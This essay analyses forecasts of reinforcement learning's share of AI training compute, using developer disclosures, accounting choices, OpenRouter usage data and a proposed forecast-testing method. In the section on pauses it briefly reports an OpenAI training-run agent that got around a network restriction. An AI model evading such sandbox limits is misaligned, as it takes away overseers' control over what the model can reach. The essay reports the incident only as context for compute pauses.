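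In the chess experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, the best share of compute for RL rose from about 20% to about 28% as model size grew from 50 million parameters (adjustable connections) to 680 million. In log odds, this is a gain of 0.39 for each tenfold increase in size. If that rate continued, the best share would reach 50% at about 180 billion parameters, over 250 times the size of the largest model in the calculation. Performance also changes little near the best split, so a developer could choose a quite different split and lose little performance.

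### A forecast from two models

Ord gave a hypothetical example in which o1's total training compute was 1.01 times its pretraining compute, and o3's was 1.1 times. The ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute is then 0.01 for o1 and 0.1 for o3. Another tenfold increase in this ratio would bring RL to 50% of the compute, and a further ninefold increase would bring it to 90%.

The forecast depends on which release of o1 marks the starting date. OpenAI released a preview on September 12, 2024 and the full model on December 5. It released o3 on April 16, 2025.

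| First date | Time for odds to grow tenfold | RL reaches 50% | RL reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 216 days | November 2025 | June 2026 |
| Full o1 | 132 days | August 2025 | December 2025 |

This is an illustration of the method, not an estimate of what happened at OpenAI. The tenfold increase from o1 to o3 comes from an OpenAI graph, but the starting level of 1% is Ord's assumption. Epoch AI cites an estimate that RL for DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model with scores similar to o1's, took about 20% as much compute as pretraining. The next table keeps the tenfold increase and the o1-preview date but changes the starting level.

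| RL relative to pretraining, o1 | RL relative to pretraining, o3 | RL reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | June 2026 |
| 1% (Ord's example) | 10% | November 2025 |
| 20% | 200% | February 2025 |

At the highest starting level, RL would have overtaken pretraining two months before o3 came out.

Two points also can't show whether the curve is logistic. A Gompertz curve through Ord's two shares reaches 50% in May 2026 but doesn't reach 90% until February 2028. Two points can't reveal a ceiling on RL's share either. If pretraining compute stayed constant, RL could reach 90% in June 2026 only if total training compute grew ninefold in the 14 months after o3. At the overall trend of about 4× a year, it would grow only fivefold.

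### What developers have disclosed

The table compares the line from o1-preview with the available figures for other developers, each converted to a share of pretraining and later training combined.

| Model or developer | Date | Reported share | Line from o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.2%, all post-training | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 17%, outside estimate for RL | 4% |
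| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 50%, RL | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Over 9%, all post-training | 53% |
| Qwen | January 2026 | About 5%, outside estimate for all post-training | 63% |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | Over 50%, all post-training | 71% |

The line was meant for OpenAI, so these figures can't refute it. But they show that the industry had no common path, since in early 2026 one developer was at about 5% and another was above 50%.

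The Grok 4 figure comes from xAI's launch chart. The written announcement, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), says only that the company ran RL "at pretraining scale" on its 200,000-chip cluster. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* adds that Grok 4 had ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3. If the two models had equal pretraining, RL's share at xAI rose from 9% to 50% between February and July 2025. That is about as fast as the line from the full release of o1, and at that rate the share would reach 90% in November 2025. Testing this would require a figure for a later Grok model.

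xAI also made a claim about its competitors. According to R&D World, co-founder Jimmy Ba said that the company's cluster allowed ten times more RL compute than any rival model had. If so, a rival with as much pretraining as Grok 4 had an RL share of at most 9% in July 2025, less than half the 20% on the line from o1-preview. But rivals keep these figures confidential, and Ba was promoting a product.

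Ord wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had probably not quite reached parity. That fits the line from o1-preview, which crosses 50% that month, much better than the line from full o1, which is already above 80%. However, this estimate is one outsider's judgment, and Ord also supplied the line's starting values.

DeepSeek is the best single company to build a series from, because it publishes more about its training than others do. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million GPU hours for pretraining and 5,000 for post-training. A year later, DeepSeek put the post-training budget for V3.2 at more than 10% of the pretraining cost. A line through these two figures, assuming exactly 10% for V3.2, reaches 50% in June 2026.

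The estimate for R1 doesn't fit that line. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) confirms that R1 started from the same base model as V3, yet its share in January 2025 was apparently about 90 times V3's share a month earlier. This is partly because V3 learned to imitate the reasoning of R1-series models during post-training, and the 5,000 hours DeepSeek counted seem to exclude the RL that produced those models. Epoch AI describes similar cases at Nvidia and Microsoft. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 0.01% as much compute for RL as for pretraining, but it had first learned from examples generated by an OpenAI reasoning model.

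Cursor used twenty times as much RL for Composer 1.5 as for the first Composer, released a few months earlier, which gives a rough second data point. If nearly all of Composer 1.5's post-training was RL, the first Composer had at least about 5% as much RL as pretraining. RL's share could therefore have risen from about 5% to over 50% within months.

The 85% that Cursor gave for Composer 2.5 isn't only for RL, so it doesn't work as a third point. Cursor had put the previous version, Composer 2, through additional pretraining before RL, and some of the 85% may be pretraining of that kind.

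### Which compute to count

Mixing data from different companies can produce almost any trend. A line from o3 in April 2025 (9%, in Ord's example) through Grok 4 in July (50%) reaches 90% by the end of September. A line from Grok 4 to Qwen in January 2026 shows RL's share falling to 5%. Neither change happened within any one company, so a series has to follow one developer, or the same group of developers throughout.

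Developers often build several models on the same pretrained base, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-4o. Suppose pretraining the base takes 100 units of compute, and RL for three successive models built on it takes 1, 10 and 100 units. A forecaster could count the base's compute in at least three ways.

| Accounting rule | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the whole base to every model | 1% | 9% | 50% |
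| Divide the base equally among the three | 3% | 23% | 75% |
| Count compute when the developer uses it | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Ord's example follows the first rule, which counts the same pretraining several times. Dividing the base model's pretraining compute among the models that share it avoids this, but nobody knows in advance how many there will be. Counting compute when it is used reflects a budget most accurately, but log odds are undefined when reinforcement learning's share is 100%, so the forecaster would have to average over periods long enough to include some pretraining. For Cursor, which starts from another company's base model, this rule would omit the original pretraining entirely.

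Developers also spend only a small part of their research compute budgets on training the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only 9.6% going to the final training runs of released models. Using stock-market filings, they put the figure at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

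If RL took half of a 9.6% slice of research compute, it would account for 4.8% of the total. Without knowing how OpenAI divided the other 90.4%, an outsider could place RL's total share anywhere from about 5% to 95%. The extremes are unlikely, but a developer might well run many RL experiments long before it puts much RL into a released model. In that case, the shift to RL would appear in the final runs later than it happened in research.

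RL's share of compute also depends on whether it is measured in FLOP or chip hours. RL uses chips less efficiently than pretraining because the model spends much of the time generating attempts. Denain and Wu allowed for this by assuming that chips reach a lower fraction of their peak speed during RL. If that fraction is 25% for pretraining and 10% for RL, an equal split of FLOP gives RL 71% of the chip hours. DeepSeek's figures for V3 are in chip hours, so they need to be converted before they can be plotted on the same graph as a share of FLOP.

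### Reasoning models' share of use

Usage shares are closer to true market shares. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to over 300 models. Reasoning models handled a negligible share of tokens early in the first quarter of 2025 and more than half by November.

The study shows the weekly shares only as a graph, so a forecast based on its text has to assume a starting value. If the share was 1% in mid-January and 50% in mid-November, the takeover time is about 10 months, and reasoning models reach 90% in April 2026. If the share was 5% in January, the takeover time is 15 months, and they reach 90% at the end of June. OpenRouter could check these dates against its own records and use the weekly values instead of an assumed starting point.

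This share can rise even if customers don't prefer reasoning. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute the rise partly to new models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, and a customer who moves to a developer's latest model may get a reasoning model without wanting one. The study also counts every token these models handle, including the customer's own text, not just those used for reasoning.

The mix of work changed as well. Programming grew from roughly 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50%, and programming requests often contain over 20,000 tokens of input, compared with an average of about 6,000 for all requests. If programmers had always used reasoning models and nobody else ever had, reasoning models' share of tokens would have risen from roughly 11% to more than 50% without any customer switching. To separate switching from a change in the mix, a forecaster would need reasoning models'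 share within each kind of work.

Shares on OpenRouter can also level off or swing widely. Openly available models grew to about a third of tokens by late 2025, and the study describes roughly 30% as an equilibrium. Chinese open models went from a low of 1.2% in one week to nearly 30% in others, but averaged 13% over the year, so a trend line ending in a peak week would be far too steep.

OpenRouter's records do not cover people who use ChatGPT or other products directly. They also do not measure how much RL goes into each model, since a developer could double the RL in every new model while the share of reasoning models stayed at 95%.

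### Pauses and new base models

A developer can also change RL's share abruptly. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused deployment-focused RL training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned RL run on hold until August 28. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause after an agent in a training run got around a network restriction. This pause covered training, evaluation and inference with tool use for its most capable models.

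Suppose a developer normally divides its training compute equally between RL and pretraining. If it stops RL for two weeks of a 13-week quarter and leaves those chips idle, RL's share for the quarter falls from 50% to 46%. If it uses the chips for pretraining instead, the share falls to 42%. If it stops both kinds of training for two weeks, the share stays at 50% but total training compute falls by 15%. OpenAI's wording in September doesn't make clear whether its pause also covered pretraining, which doesn't involve tools, so outsiders can't tell whether the pause lowered RL's share.

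The effect also depends on how the forecaster records the shares. A pause appears as a dip in a quarterly series, but a series with one entry per released model might show only a later release date, which flattens the line.

Two-week pauses are small compared with the growth in the worked forecast, where the log odds rise by almost 1 each quarter. A new base model can have a much larger effect. If one model uses equal amounts of RL and pretraining, and the next uses the same amount of RL but ten times as much pretraining, RL's share falls from 50% to 9%. That would undo seven months of growth on the line from o1-preview. OpenAI's newly pretrained base for GPT-5.5 could have caused such a fall, though the company has not published the split between RL and pretraining.

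### A test others could run

A leading developer could test the substitution model with its own records. An outside group could run a similar test on OpenRouter's weekly shares.

1. **Series.** For each developer, record the FLOP used in RL and in pretraining for all large runs, whether or not the model was released. Count the attempts that models generate during RL. Decide in advance where to put synthetic data, imitation of other models and continued pretraining.
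2. **Frequency.** Add up the compute by quarter and use a rolling total of four quarters, so that the share doesn't jump to 100% whenever no pretraining takes place. OpenRouter's shares can stay weekly.
3. **Held-out period.** Fit the line to the first four quarterly shares and forecast the next four. Then add one quarter, refit and forecast again. For OpenRouter, fit 26 weeks and forecast 13 weeks ahead, moving forward a month at a time.
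4. **Error measure.** Score each forecast by the absolute error in percentage points, and average the errors separately for each distance ahead. Log odds would give too much weight to small errors near 0% and 100%. Publish an 80% range with each forecast and count how often it contains the true share.
5. **Rivals.** Compare the results with a forecast that the share will not change and with a straight line through the shares themselves, capped at 0% and 100%.

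The rival forecasts matter because each would be the most accurate in a different future. Suppose RL's share has been 10%, 18% and 31% in three successive periods. It could continue along the logistic curve to 47% and 64%, or level off at 36% and 37% as the developer finds its preferred split. The table gives the average error over the two forecast periods, in percentage points.

| Forecast | Share keeps rising | Share levels off |
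|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0 | 19 |
| Straight line through shares | 10 | 9 |
| No change | 25 | 6 |

All three forecasts start from the same data, which look perfectly logistic. The logistic forecast is worth using only if it is more accurate than the other two over many forecasts and at several developers. Overlapping forecasts for one developer don't count as independent successes, since a single new base model could make several of them fail or succeed at once.

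The test also needs a rule for missing information. *End of pre-training era for language models* is a question on the prediction site Manifold about whether any frontier language model will use more compute for fine-tuning than for pretraining before 2026. Its rules count RL as fine-tuning, allow an extra year for evidence to emerge, and cancel the question if the answer is still unclear. Grok 4 came out before the deadline, but a chart showed it only near parity between the two kinds of compute. Composer 1.5 passed parity about six weeks after the deadline.

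Developers could avoid most of this uncertainty without revealing their compute budgets. An independent auditor could check the records and publish only the forecast errors of the three methods.
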